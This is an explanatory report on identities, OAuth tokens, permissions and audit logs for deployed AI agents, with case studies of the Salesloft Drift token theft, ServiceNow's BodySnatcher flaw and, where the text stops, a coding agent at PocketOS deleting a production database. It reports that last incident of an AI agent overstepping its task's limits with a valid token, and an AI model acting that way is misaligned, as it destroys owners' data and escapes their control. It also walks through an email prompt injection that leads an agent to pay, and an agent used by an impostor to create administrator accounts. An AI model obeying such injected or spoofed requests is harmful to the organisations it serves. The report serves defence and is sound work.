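# Operational security of deployed AI agents: service identities, permissions and evidence retention

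## How an AI agent gets access to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Organisations use agents to answer email, search files, update databases, change settings in cloud services and pay bills. To do any of this, an agent needs an account or other credential with permissions attached, just as an employee or an ordinary program does, and the system it connects to must accept both. Operational security for agents means controlling those accounts and permissions, and keeping records good enough to establish later what an agent did and on whose behalf.

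*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid software that joins a language model to conventional components such as a memory and a set of tools. Some tools only fetch information, by searching or reading a file. Others change something outside the agent, by sending an email, writing a file or running a command. Companies have long given accounts to software. A payroll program with its own login raises few new questions, because its programmers fixed in advance what it does with that login. An agent chooses among its tools while it runs, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out, and text it has just read can influence the choice. Its permissions therefore matter more than a payroll program's, because they, rather than its code, set the outer limit on what it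 can do.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose that Ruth, a clerk in accounts payable, asks her company's agent to pay invoice 4471 from a printing firm. Her manager has already approved the invoice. Ruth has signed in with a password and a code from her phone. This is authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation is the separate decision whether that party may do what it asks. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction in the 1970s for computers with many users, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. So far, the only credential in use is Ruth's session, and the only authority is hers. The agent's application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, logs her sign-in and her message.

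The application sends the message to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a short structured text with the name of a tool, say `pay_invoice`, and the invoice number. Developers call this a tool call, although it is only a proposal. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more tools. (A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead.) So the model holds no credential and exercises no authority at this step. A well-designed application logs the proposed call and the text that led to it, because the finance system will receive neither.

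Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorisation decision, not the decision itself. Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a tool list shows what an agent can invoke, but not what it is permitted to do. The separation between model and credential can fail if one of the tools runs shell commands, because the model can request the contents of a configuration file, and any key in that file then becomes part of the text the model processes. Zhou and Zhang describe designs that avoid this by keeping credentials with an intermediary, which checks each request and carries it out itself.

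Next the application attaches an access token, a string that a program presents to a service to gain access. Such tokens usually come from OAuth, the standard by which a user or organisation grants an application limited access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth was meant to replace. Users gave their passwords to outside applications, which stored them and gained far more access than they needed. A user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. Under OAuth, Ruth or an administrator approves the application's access, and an authorisation server then issues the application its own token. The token has a lifetime and a scope, the set of operations and resources that it permits.

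The authorisation server often also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived token that the application uses to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. The application now holds the credentials, and may still hold them after Ruth has gone home. It can use them for whatever the original approval covered. Any record that the token was issued is kept by the authorisation server.

The access token in Ruth's case is a bearer token. The companion standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The application places the token in the header of a web request to the finance system. If the token has expired or been revoked, the finance system refuses the request with the error `invalid_token`. If the token is valid but its scope does not cover payments,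 the error is `insufficient_scope`. The finance system may also apply its own rules, such as rejecting invoices that no manager has approved.

The check establishes that this token may make payments, but not that Ruth asked for this payment, because her message is not part of the check. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `email.send` does not encode a task or a recipient. A scope for payments would be no more specific.

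The finance system then makes the payment and writes an entry in its audit log, the record of who did what, to which resource, when and under whose authority. CSF Tools' *Audit Record Content* reproduces a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requirement that such entries include the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The application now has Ruth's message and the tool call, the authorisation server has the record of issuing the token, and the finance system has the record of the payment. An investigator must join these records, using timestamps or an identifier common to all three, before the shortest retention period (the time an organisation keeps a record before deleting it) runs out.

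### Whose name goes in the log

Organisations have three main choices about whose name to issue the token in, and the finance system's log differs under each.

The agent can work inside Ruth's own session, for instance through her logged-in browser. This is impersonation, which means acting under someone else's identity so that the record shows only that person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one token for another, describes the impersonating party as "indistinguishable" from the person within the rights that the token covers. Impersonation has the advantage of limiting the agent to what Ruth can do, but that includes tasks she would never hand over. If she later denies having made a payment, the finance log cannot show whether she or the agent made it. An OAuth token in Ruth's name can improve the record slightly, because it can carry an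 identifier for the application that requested it. If the finance system copies that identifier into its log, the log will contain some trace of the agent.

An agent that uses a shared service account does not act under Ruth's identity. The account is a service identity, an account or credential that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person, and the agent uses the same one for everybody. Hardt explains that OAuth also lets an application obtain a token with its own credentials, under terms arranged beforehand. The account works overnight and continues to work when staff leave, but the finance log records every payment under the same identity. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word principal for an entity to which a system grants permissions, and called it "the unit of accountability". If forty clerks share a principal, nobody can tell from the finance log alone which of them was responsible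 for a payment. An older NIST requirement, reproduced by CSF Tools, says that organisations must be able to trace actions to individual users. An organisation with a shared account can meet it only by matching the finance log against the agent's own log.

The shared account also needs the combined permissions for all its users' tasks. A trainee who is not authorised to make payments might still get the agent to make one, unless the application checks the trainee's permissions before it sends the request.

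The remaining choice is to give the agent its own identity and let it act for Ruth with part of her authority. This is called delegation, and it makes both parties visible in the record. In the token format that Jones and colleagues set out, the `sub` field names the person and the `act` field names the party acting for that person. If one agent passes work to another, nested `act` fields preserve the chain. Microsoft's Entra identity service offers agents an identity separate from any user's. An agent working on its own obtains tokens in its own name, and an agent that a user has called can obtain tokens for that user. According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs cover operations that an agent identity starts or performs.

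| Arrangement | Authority behind the payment | Entry in the finance system's log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own session | All of Ruth's | `user=ruth action=pay invoice=4471 result=ok` | Whether Ruth or the agent made the payment |
| Shared service account | The account's, the same for every user | `user=svc-agent action=pay invoice=4471 result=ok` | Who asked for the payment |
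| Agent's own identity with delegated permissions | The part of Ruth's that the agent received | `user=ruth actor=invoice-agent action=pay invoice=4471 result=ok` | Whether Ruth asked for this payment or something else led the model to it |

In theory, the delegated arrangement gives the best record, an entry with two names. This requires the authorisation server to issue a token containing both names, which Jones and colleagues leave to the server's discretion, and the finance system to record both. McGuinness (2026) finds in the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token. Work on token exchange and on workload identity (credentials for running software) is meant to close such gaps. Until it does, an organisation that has given its agents identities still has to check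 whether both names appear in the finance log.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The traditional rule for deciding how much of Ruth's authority the agent should receive is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* includes "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well enough. Surapani and colleagues apply the rule at several levels. For the invoice agent, it would mean no tool for adding new suppliers, a payment tool that is available only when the current step needs it, and arguments limited to invoice 4471 and the printing firm's account. The finance system would return a confirmation without the firm's full bank details. A second agent that only reads invoices would not inherit the right to pay them.

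The rule is harder to follow for agents than for payroll programs, and nobody has found a way of granting permissions that suits every task. Ruth states a goal, and the agent works out the steps. Zhou and Zhang observe that different routes to the same goal can need different permissions, so developers who cannot predict the route have a reason to grant broad permissions at the start. They could instead issue each permission when the agent needs it and have a human confirm the risky ones, but Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people out and push them towards blanket approvals.

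Narrow permissions also leave a problem that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

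A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, they would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The same can happen to an agent when an administrator connects another tool.

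Least privilege would have partly helped at Tymshare. If the compiler's licence had covered only the statistics file, it could not have destroyed the billing records. But Hardy points out that a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it as the output file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. Neither capability would work for the other file. Surapani and colleagues think this approach could remove the root cause of confused deputies in agent systems, but in the work they reviewed they found no framework that enforces it from the user through to the tool.

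An agent can receive the misleading request through prompt injection, which is text in an email, file or web page that a model treats as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and reserve "direct" for instructions that an attacker adds to the user's own input. Surapani and colleagues work through a case close to Ruth's. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a sentence requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on its own restriction to reading. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The service that receives the payment call can authenticate the caller but cannot determine that a stranger's email prompted the payment. The attacker needs only an email address to write to, whereas Hardy's user had an account at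 Tymshare.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose unauthorised actions less often. They recommend it as a first filter, but note that it does not always work and leaves no record of a decision. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more pessimistic about the cause. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" instructions from data, and an agent as an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, it is safer to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to limit what the agent could then do.

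### What the payment takes on trust

Ruth's payment rests on four assumptions, and each of them failed in at least one deployed system in 2025 or 2026.

The finance system accepts a bearer token from anyone who holds it, so a thief's request can look exactly like the agent's. Some tokens also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key. A copied token is then useless without the key, but a thief who controls the agent's server may have both.

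It also assumes that someone verified the claimed identity. Instead of checking Ruth's password itself, the finance system relies on the authorisation server, which relies on an earlier sign-in. An agent that takes requests by email or chat may rely only on the name on a message. Later systems cannot detect a weak check at an earlier step, because the resulting token looks the same as one issued after a strong check.

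Whoever approves an agent's scope assumes that the permissions will match the task, perhaps months before a given invoice exists. The finance system can enforce that scope exactly and still make a payment that nobody wanted. The cause may be an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model, and if the agent's token allows more than the task requires, either can lead to any action the token allows.

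Finally, the investigator assumes that the log is complete, meaning that every route to the data creates an entry, each entry names everyone involved, and nobody has deleted any entries. A missing entry shows that nothing happened only if these assumptions hold. If some route leaves no entry, a file that an agent has read that way looks the same in the log as an untouched file.

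## Salesloft Drift, 2025: stolen tokens of a chat agent open hundreds of companies' data

In August 2025 thieves copied customer records from hundreds of companies by using access tokens belonging to a chat agent called Drift. Most of the records were in Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep information about customers, sales and support requests. Salesforce let the thieves in because they presented valid bearer tokens. The thieves did not break into the companies' own networks or deceive their staff.

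### Why Drift held its customers' tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that lost data in the theft, had used it to let anyone on its site contact the company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a platform with dozens of AI agents that research companies and people and identify likely buyers. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record's *Salesloft*.

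Drift worked with the records in a customer's Salesforce account and, if the customer chose, with its email. Visitors arrive at any hour, so the agent could not wait for an employee to sign in each time. Instead, the customer approved the connection once, and Drift kept the resulting OAuth tokens for later use. A customer could revoke its token but could not control how Salesloft stored it. In CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, Sam Curry, security chief at the security company Zscaler, says he did not know how Salesloft stored the tokens, only that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

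### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft traced the theft to its account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said an intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs). During the same months, the intruder explored the Salesloft and Drift applications, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. By early September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were in the AWS environment, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*.

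Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported for Google's threat intelligence group that the queries against customers' Salesforce data ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Cloudflare's timeline records the theft of its own data to the second. At 22:14:08 UTC on 12 August, the intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential, and a second later requested a list of every type of record there. Over the next two days, the intruder counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up the limits on automated requests. The intruder returned on 16 August, after nearly 48 hours, to count the support cases, then exported the data on 17 August from a new network address in just over three minutes.

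On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended the attackers' access through Drift, but they had taken Cloudflare's data three days earlier, and nobody told Cloudflare until 23 August.

On 28 August Google's investigators found that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. This contradicted Salesloft's earlier statement that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products two days later, but not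 Drift. Salesloft has since announced that it is gradually retiring Drift.

### Counting the victims

The most commonly quoted figure is 700, but sources use it to count different groups. Austin Larsen of Google told The Record of "at least 700 victims". BeyondMachines puts Google's count at more than 700 *potentially* affected organisations, and adds that Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". CyberScoop uses the figure for Drift customers that the thieves targeted, including the identity company Okta, which lost nothing. The safest interpretation of 700 is the number of organisations that the stolen tokens put at risk.

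Far fewer companies have publicly confirmed that they were affected. The Hacker News counted 22 in early September, and CyberScoop later counted nearly 40, more than half of them cybersecurity vendors. That total is a minimum, because companies that lost only business contact details may not have disclosed it.

### Passwords in the support cases

Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data. Support cases can contain such credentials because customers sometimes paste logs or keys into requests for help. Cloudflare does not ask customers to do this, but it found 104 API tokens for Cloudflare accounts when it scanned the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity linked to them.

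If a customer had pasted a key into a Cloudflare support case, the thieves could try it on that customer's own systems, even if the customer had never heard of Drift. They seem to have started testing keys early. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone at the same network address checked whether a Cloudflare customer's API token still worked, and it did not. Cloudflare could not identify the token's source but suggests it may have been another Drift customer.

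### Neither sign-in checks nor the model made a difference

Salesforce does not ask the holder of an OAuth token for a password or a code from a phone, because the customer has already approved the access. The FBI's alert *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes both the Drift thieves (UNC6395) and another group that stole Salesforce data, UNC6040. Members of UNC6040 phoned call centres, posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a malicious application. Training can help staff recognise such calls, but the Drift thieves did not need to deceive any customer's employees.

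The language model played no part either. The thieves sent their queries straight to Salesforce, so they would have taken the same records even if Drift's model had resisted every prompt injection and never made a false statement. Larsen and colleagues also found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. It checked the tokens and answered the requests they permitted, but this relied on the false assumption that whoever presents an agent's token is the agent.

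### What the logs could still prove

The thieves used Drift's credentials, so their requests appeared in Salesforce under Drift's service identity, and investigators had to distinguish them from Drift's genuine requests by other means. Larsen and colleagues published network addresses, many of them exits from the anonymising network Tor, and the labels that the thieves' programs sent to identify themselves. The label `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0` is distinctive, but `python-requests/2.32.4` is the default for a common programming library and is weak evidence unless the request also came from a suspicious address.

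The thieves also tried to remove evidence. At Cloudflare, they deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare says this hid the primary evidence, but its team reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the thieves had deleted query jobs but that the logs were unaffected. The stolen token evidently allowed the thieves to delete jobs but not the log entries about them, so investigators could still use those entries to trace the theft.

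Even so, no victim had the whole record. Larsen and colleagues told customers to open a support case with Salesforce to get the specific queries that the thieves had run. Only Salesloft could explain how a token had left its systems, and Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that Okta did not know. Salesloft needed records going back to March, roughly five months before the first public warning, a gap that matters for any rule on how long to keep logs.

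### Which remedies would have worked

A shorter token lifetime would have stopped the thieves' first request to Salesforce only if the token had expired by then, and Salesloft has not published the date of the theft. Short-lived access tokens also do little if the thief has the refresh token and whatever else the authorisation server requires to renew access. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its integrations every week. The thieves exported its Salesforce data about four and a half days after they first logged in, so a weekly replacement might or might not have come in time. Thieves who expected one could have skipped the exploration and gone straight to the three-minute export. If they still had access to Drift's AWS environment, they could also have taken the new token.

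The defence with the best evidence is accepting connections only from approved network addresses. Okta had restricted its Salesforce account this way. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company's logs showed attempts to use a stolen Drift token, and that the restriction blocked all of them, so the thieves got no data. Zscaler had no such restriction and lost customer contact details and the text of some support cases. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta also escaped a similar attack that autumn through Gainsight, another supplier with access to Salesforce accounts.

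An IP address limit works only if the supplier lists the addresses it uses, as Drift had done, and the receiving service enforces the list. Salesforce can do this, but Okta says that many providers cannot. Setting it up can take days or weeks of testing. The thieves gave up quickly at Okta, where Bradbury saw only a "short burst of attempts". The limit would not have stopped an intruder who could send requests from Drift's own servers, because their addresses were approved.

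Tokens bound to a key would act at the same point without relying on addresses. Bradbury recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth. The application creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and sends the public key when it requests a token. The authorisation server ties the token to that public key. With every later request, the application signs a short statement containing the URL it is calling and the time, and the receiving service checks the signature against the public key. Someone who has copied only the token cannot produce the signature. Okta mentions mutual TLS as an alternative, in which the application and the service present certificates to each other when they connect.

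Bradbury thinks DPoP could have prevented the central problem in the Drift attack. This is plausible if Drift would have kept the private keys out of the thieves' reach. Storing a key in separate hardware can make it impossible to copy, but an intruder who controls the application may still be able to get requests signed. Outsiders cannot settle the question until Salesloft explains how the thieves got the tokens out of its systems. Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, escaped the attack because of the address limit.

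A narrower scope would have reduced what the thieves could take, though it would not have kept them out. The token for Cloudflare's account let them list every type of record, read the table of users and export the text of support cases in bulk. A website chat agent may well need contact details, but it probably does not need years of support correspondence unless the customer also uses it for support. The losses at Dynatrace, a software company, show roughly what a narrower token would have exposed. According to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a list of public disclosures, Dynatrace kept no support cases in Salesforce and lost only business contact information. The email tokens were already narrower, since each worked only for an account that the customer had specifically connected to Drift.

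An inventory of integrations would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Zscaler stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, and knew the token was still active. It planned to retire the token by the end of August, after making sure nothing still used it. Revoking it in July would have blocked the thieves' first request, so an auditor should test whether tokens for retired integrations still work.

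Inventories also tend to miss connections that employees make themselves. Context AI, whose AI agents acted in users' other applications, reports in its *Security Update* (2026) that an intruder probably took users' OAuth tokens from its AWS environment. The intruder apparently used one to access the Google Workspace of Vercel, a cloud hosting company. Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's account and then read customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

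Almost the same sequence occurred in June 2026 at Klue, which sells an AI platform for tracking competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that on 11 June an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue with its customers' systems. The code collected credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce alerted Klue on 12 June, and Klue shut down the affected parts of the service and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning, but this was too late for many customers. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, reports bulk theft of customer records, extortion emails and more than a dozen confirmed victims. One of them, the security company Huntress, traced the break-in to a long-dormant credential from an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue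 breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. FINRA's list also includes BeyondTrust, HackerOne and Tanium, which had all disclosed that the Drift theft affected them.

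## ServiceNow, 2025: an email address accepted as proof of identity

A flaw in ServiceNow that came to light two months after the Drift thefts would have let an attacker act as an employee using only the employee's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. The attacker could then have run AI agents with that employee's permissions. Unlike the Drift thieves, who needed a stolen token for each customer whose records they copied, the attacker would not have needed any customer's credential. ServiceNow has found no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

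Large organisations use ServiceNow's platform to handle IT support, staff requests and customer service. Aaron Costello, head of security research at AppOmni, which sells protection for such platforms, discovered the flaw and named it BodySnatcher. MITRE's public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-12420*, 2026).

### Two checks, and neither was on the person

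ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows called topics to reset a password or file a support ticket. Through the Virtual Agent API, employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The platform must determine which outside service sent a message and which employee wrote it.

ServiceNow identifies the service by checking a secret. Each customer creates this secret in its own instance (copy of the platform), under the procedure in ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication*. The sender can also use the secret to sign each message.

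ServiceNow identifies the employee through account linking, which matches a chat user to a ServiceNow account. Customers can make this automatic. According to ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, a user whose email address is the same in both places is then "linked (authenticated)" without any prompt. This is defensible for Slack or Teams, where the employee has already signed in. The documentation's example script reads the address from a web response, in a field that Microsoft uses for sign-in names, so it seems to rely on an address supplied by Microsoft rather than by the user.

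ServiceNow later extended the API so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own. The Now Assist AI Agents application added new providers, the records that define how an outside service connects. AppOmni found that these providers came with the same fixed secret in every customer's instance. They also linked accounts using only an email address, which the caller supplied.

Either weakness would have done less harm alone. A caller with only the shared secret was still an unidentified outsider to Virtual Agent. If each customer had had its own secret, an attacker would have had to steal it before exploiting the email linking. Together, the weaknesses let a stranger impersonate the trusted service and then use any employee's email address to act as that employee.

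Multi-factor login and single sign-on (one sign-in with the employer's identity service that other applications accept) could not help, because both take effect when a person logs in, and nobody logs in to ServiceNow in a linked chat. Linking replaces the login, and the platform then treats the conversation as the employee's. For conversations by text message, ServiceNow documents a stronger form of linking that asks a verification question and requires a second factor before it links the account, but the new providers did not use it.

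### What the agents added

AppOmni considers these faults by themselves a "relatively minimal" risk. An impostor could have messaged the human support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account, but would not have seen the reply, because ServiceNow sent replies to an address set in advance.

Costello then found that an internal topic, reachable through the same channel, could run AI agents. An agent could run if it was active and the user had permission to call it, even if no one had deployed it to a channel with Now Assist switched on. Administrators had generally understood that an agent could not run outside testing without that deployment.

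ServiceNow uses access lists to control who may call an agent and a "run as" setting to control whose permissions the agent uses, according to its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. If that setting is "dynamic user", the agent runs as whoever called it. It also inherits all of that person's roles unless an administrator restricts them, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*. Both controls depend on the platform identifying the user correctly, so an impostor who passes as an administrator gets through both.

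For the demonstration, Costello used an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer with the application. One of the agent's tools could create records in any table, including those that hold users and their roles. Running as an administrator, the agent created a new user and made that user an administrator too. Costello could then log in to the new account normally.

The tool asked for confirmation before each change, but the platform accepted the answer from the same conversation, so Costello could approve the changes without seeing the questions. This kind of confirmation can catch an agent's mistakes but not an impostor. The model carried out a request that appeared to come from an administrator, and unlike in a prompt injection, there was no hidden instruction for it to resist.

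### Ten weeks from patch to publication

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts on 30 October. ServiceNow also replaced the shared secret, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. Its advisory remained available only through a customer portal, according to The Stack.

ServiceNow reserved the catalogue number on 28 October, two days before the patch, but the public entry did not appear until 12 January 2026. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers who run the software themselves time to update. They had to install at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and at least version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

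AppOmni told cloud customers they did not need to do anything. But in the MITRE entry, ServiceNow lists "hosted customers with unique configurations" among those it gave updates to, and recommends that customers apply an update if they have not done so. A hosted customer with an unusual setup therefore had reason to check its version.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the October fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in an assessment dated 14 January. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420* lists a score of 0.001 from a system that predicts exploitation, or a chance of about one in a thousand over the following 30 days. The flaw can still have a severity score of 9.3 because that score reflects how easy an attack would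 be and how much damage it could do. The prediction covers only future exploitation, so investigators need logs to determine whether anyone exploited the flaw in the months before the patch.

### An impostor's actions under the victim's name

An account created this way would have appeared in the log under one name, whoever had made the request, as would a payment from Ruth's own session. In simplified form, the entry would have read `user=admin action=create_user result=ok`. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs "do not surface" whether someone had spoofed the user.

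Costello suggests checking the transaction logs, which record requests to the platform, for an unfamiliar network address, and looking for a new account with an external email address. An unfamiliar network address is weaker evidence at a company whose administrators legitimately use outside agents, because those agents' requests also come from a server rather than the administrator's computer.

ServiceNow also has an official impersonation feature that lets an administrator act as another user. According to an answer on ServiceNow's community forum, in *How to view all system activities performed by a user*, the platform records these actions as the impersonated user's and marks the start and end of the session separately. ServiceNow says a 2026 release added a table of who impersonated whom. An optional setting, described in ServiceNow's *Enable impersonation tracking in audit logs*, now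 also records both identities in the audit table.

These additions would probably not have exposed BodySnatcher. The platform had accepted the caller as the real administrator, so it had no second person to record. A protocol that records both user and agent could add the agent's name, but the user's name would still be wrong.

The evidence is also kept only briefly. ServiceNow's *User impersonation auditing* gives seven days as the default retention period for transaction logs, though administrators can change it. If the same default applied in October 2025, a customer checking on the day of the patch could have looked back only to the day of Costello's report. A hosted customer who first heard of the flaw in January would have had no transaction logs from before the patch. After a different ServiceNow flaw in June 2026, TechInformed passed on advice to review at least 90 days of access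 and transaction logs, which customers using the seven-day default could not do. ServiceNow may have kept its own logs for longer, but its finding of no exploitation is no more reliable than those logs.

TechInformed connects the problem to a NIST control meant to stop people from falsely denying their actions. BodySnatcher could instead have caused the log to attribute a new account to an administrator who truthfully denied creating it.

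### How serious was it?

AppOmni, which sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". An attacker without an account could have gained full control of a customer's ServiceNow instance. AppOmni says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications.

TechInformed is more cautious. It notes that ServiceNow fixed the vulnerability months before the public heard of it, and it recommends the official description as the safest baseline. That description says only that an outsider could impersonate a user and do what that user was entitled to do. The two descriptions differ little in practice, because an outsider impersonating an administrator could create other administrators.

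Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) offers a better objection to the words "AI-driven". It blames a built-in credential, a weak identity check and excessive permissions, and one of its headings is "The issue wasn't the AI model". Snyk sells tools for finding such errors, so it has an interest in this explanation, but an example from software without agents supports it.

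*AuraForge* (2026), a study of security supervision for coding agents, describes a similar flaw in Sentry, an error-tracking tool for developers. When a single sign-on login arrived with the email address of an existing account, Sentry asked for confirmation before linking the two. The code checked that the account existed, but not that it belonged to the person confirming. The fix added one comparison, between the account in the current session and the account to be linked. AI coding agents asked to write the same function produced four solutions that checked only whether anyone was logged in. The flaw can evidently arise in products that contain no AI agent, and developers who have AI agents write this code may reintroduce it.

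Snyk is right about the cause, but AppOmni has a point about the consequences, because the same faults allowed little more than a misleading message until the channel could run agents. ServiceNow itself classified the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The claim that it was the most severe to date rests on the harm it could have caused, and the Drift thefts did far more actual harm. ServiceNow's platform has had other serious flaws since, including three critical ones in the AI Platform that Techzine reported in August 2026. A month earlier, ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* covered reports of attacks on another flaw, although ServiceNow said it had no information indicating exploitation.

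### Repairs at three points

AppOmni regards the new secret and the removal of the example agent as fixes for one case, because customers can build the same weaknesses into their own integrations. It recommends requiring a second factor whenever the platform links an account, which would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. A separate secret for each customer would have limited the damage from a leak, but anyone holding a customer's secret could still have impersonated any of its employees. Requiring a second factor brings back the interruption that automatic linking was meant to remove. AppOmni also warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must carry out the check.

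It next recommends reviewing agents before they are deployed. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower can require approval from a designated "AI steward". A review limited to deployment would have missed the agent in Costello's demonstration, which came with the application and could run without being deployed to any channel. The review therefore has to cover vendor-supplied agents and check their tools, since few agents need a tool that can write to every table.

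Role masking limits the damage even when the identity check fails. It gives an agent that runs as the calling user only those of the user's roles that are also on an approved list. An agent for ordering laptops would then lack administrator powers even if an administrator called it. Such limits also matter for an attack that AppOmni had described two months earlier. According to CyberScoop, a user with few permissions plants instructions in a record, and a more privileged user's agent reads them and uses other agents to carry them out. A second factor at account linking would not prevent this, because every user is genuine. ServiceNow said the agents' behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

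Finally, AppOmni advises customers to switch off agents that nobody uses. The AI Control Tower flags those idle for more than 90 days. It is safer to deactivate the sample agents that come with an application as soon as it is installed, because waiting for the flag would leave three months of unnecessary exposure. Costello told The Stack that customers have little control over a vendor's agents and mostly depend on the vendor to fix them, but are responsible for the safeguards on agents they build themselves.

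## PocketOS, 2026: a coding agent deletes a database with a valid token

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's production database. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The agent used a valid access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses, and the company did not know that the token could also delete data. Unlike in the Drift thefts, nobody had stolen the token, and nobody had posed as its owner, as the ServiceNow flaw would have allowed.

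PocketOS and Railway, the company that hosted its database, have both published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, when he still believed that three months of data were gone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway three days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree about the command and the token, but not about how far customers could restrict Railway's tokens or what happened to the backups.

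### Nine seconds

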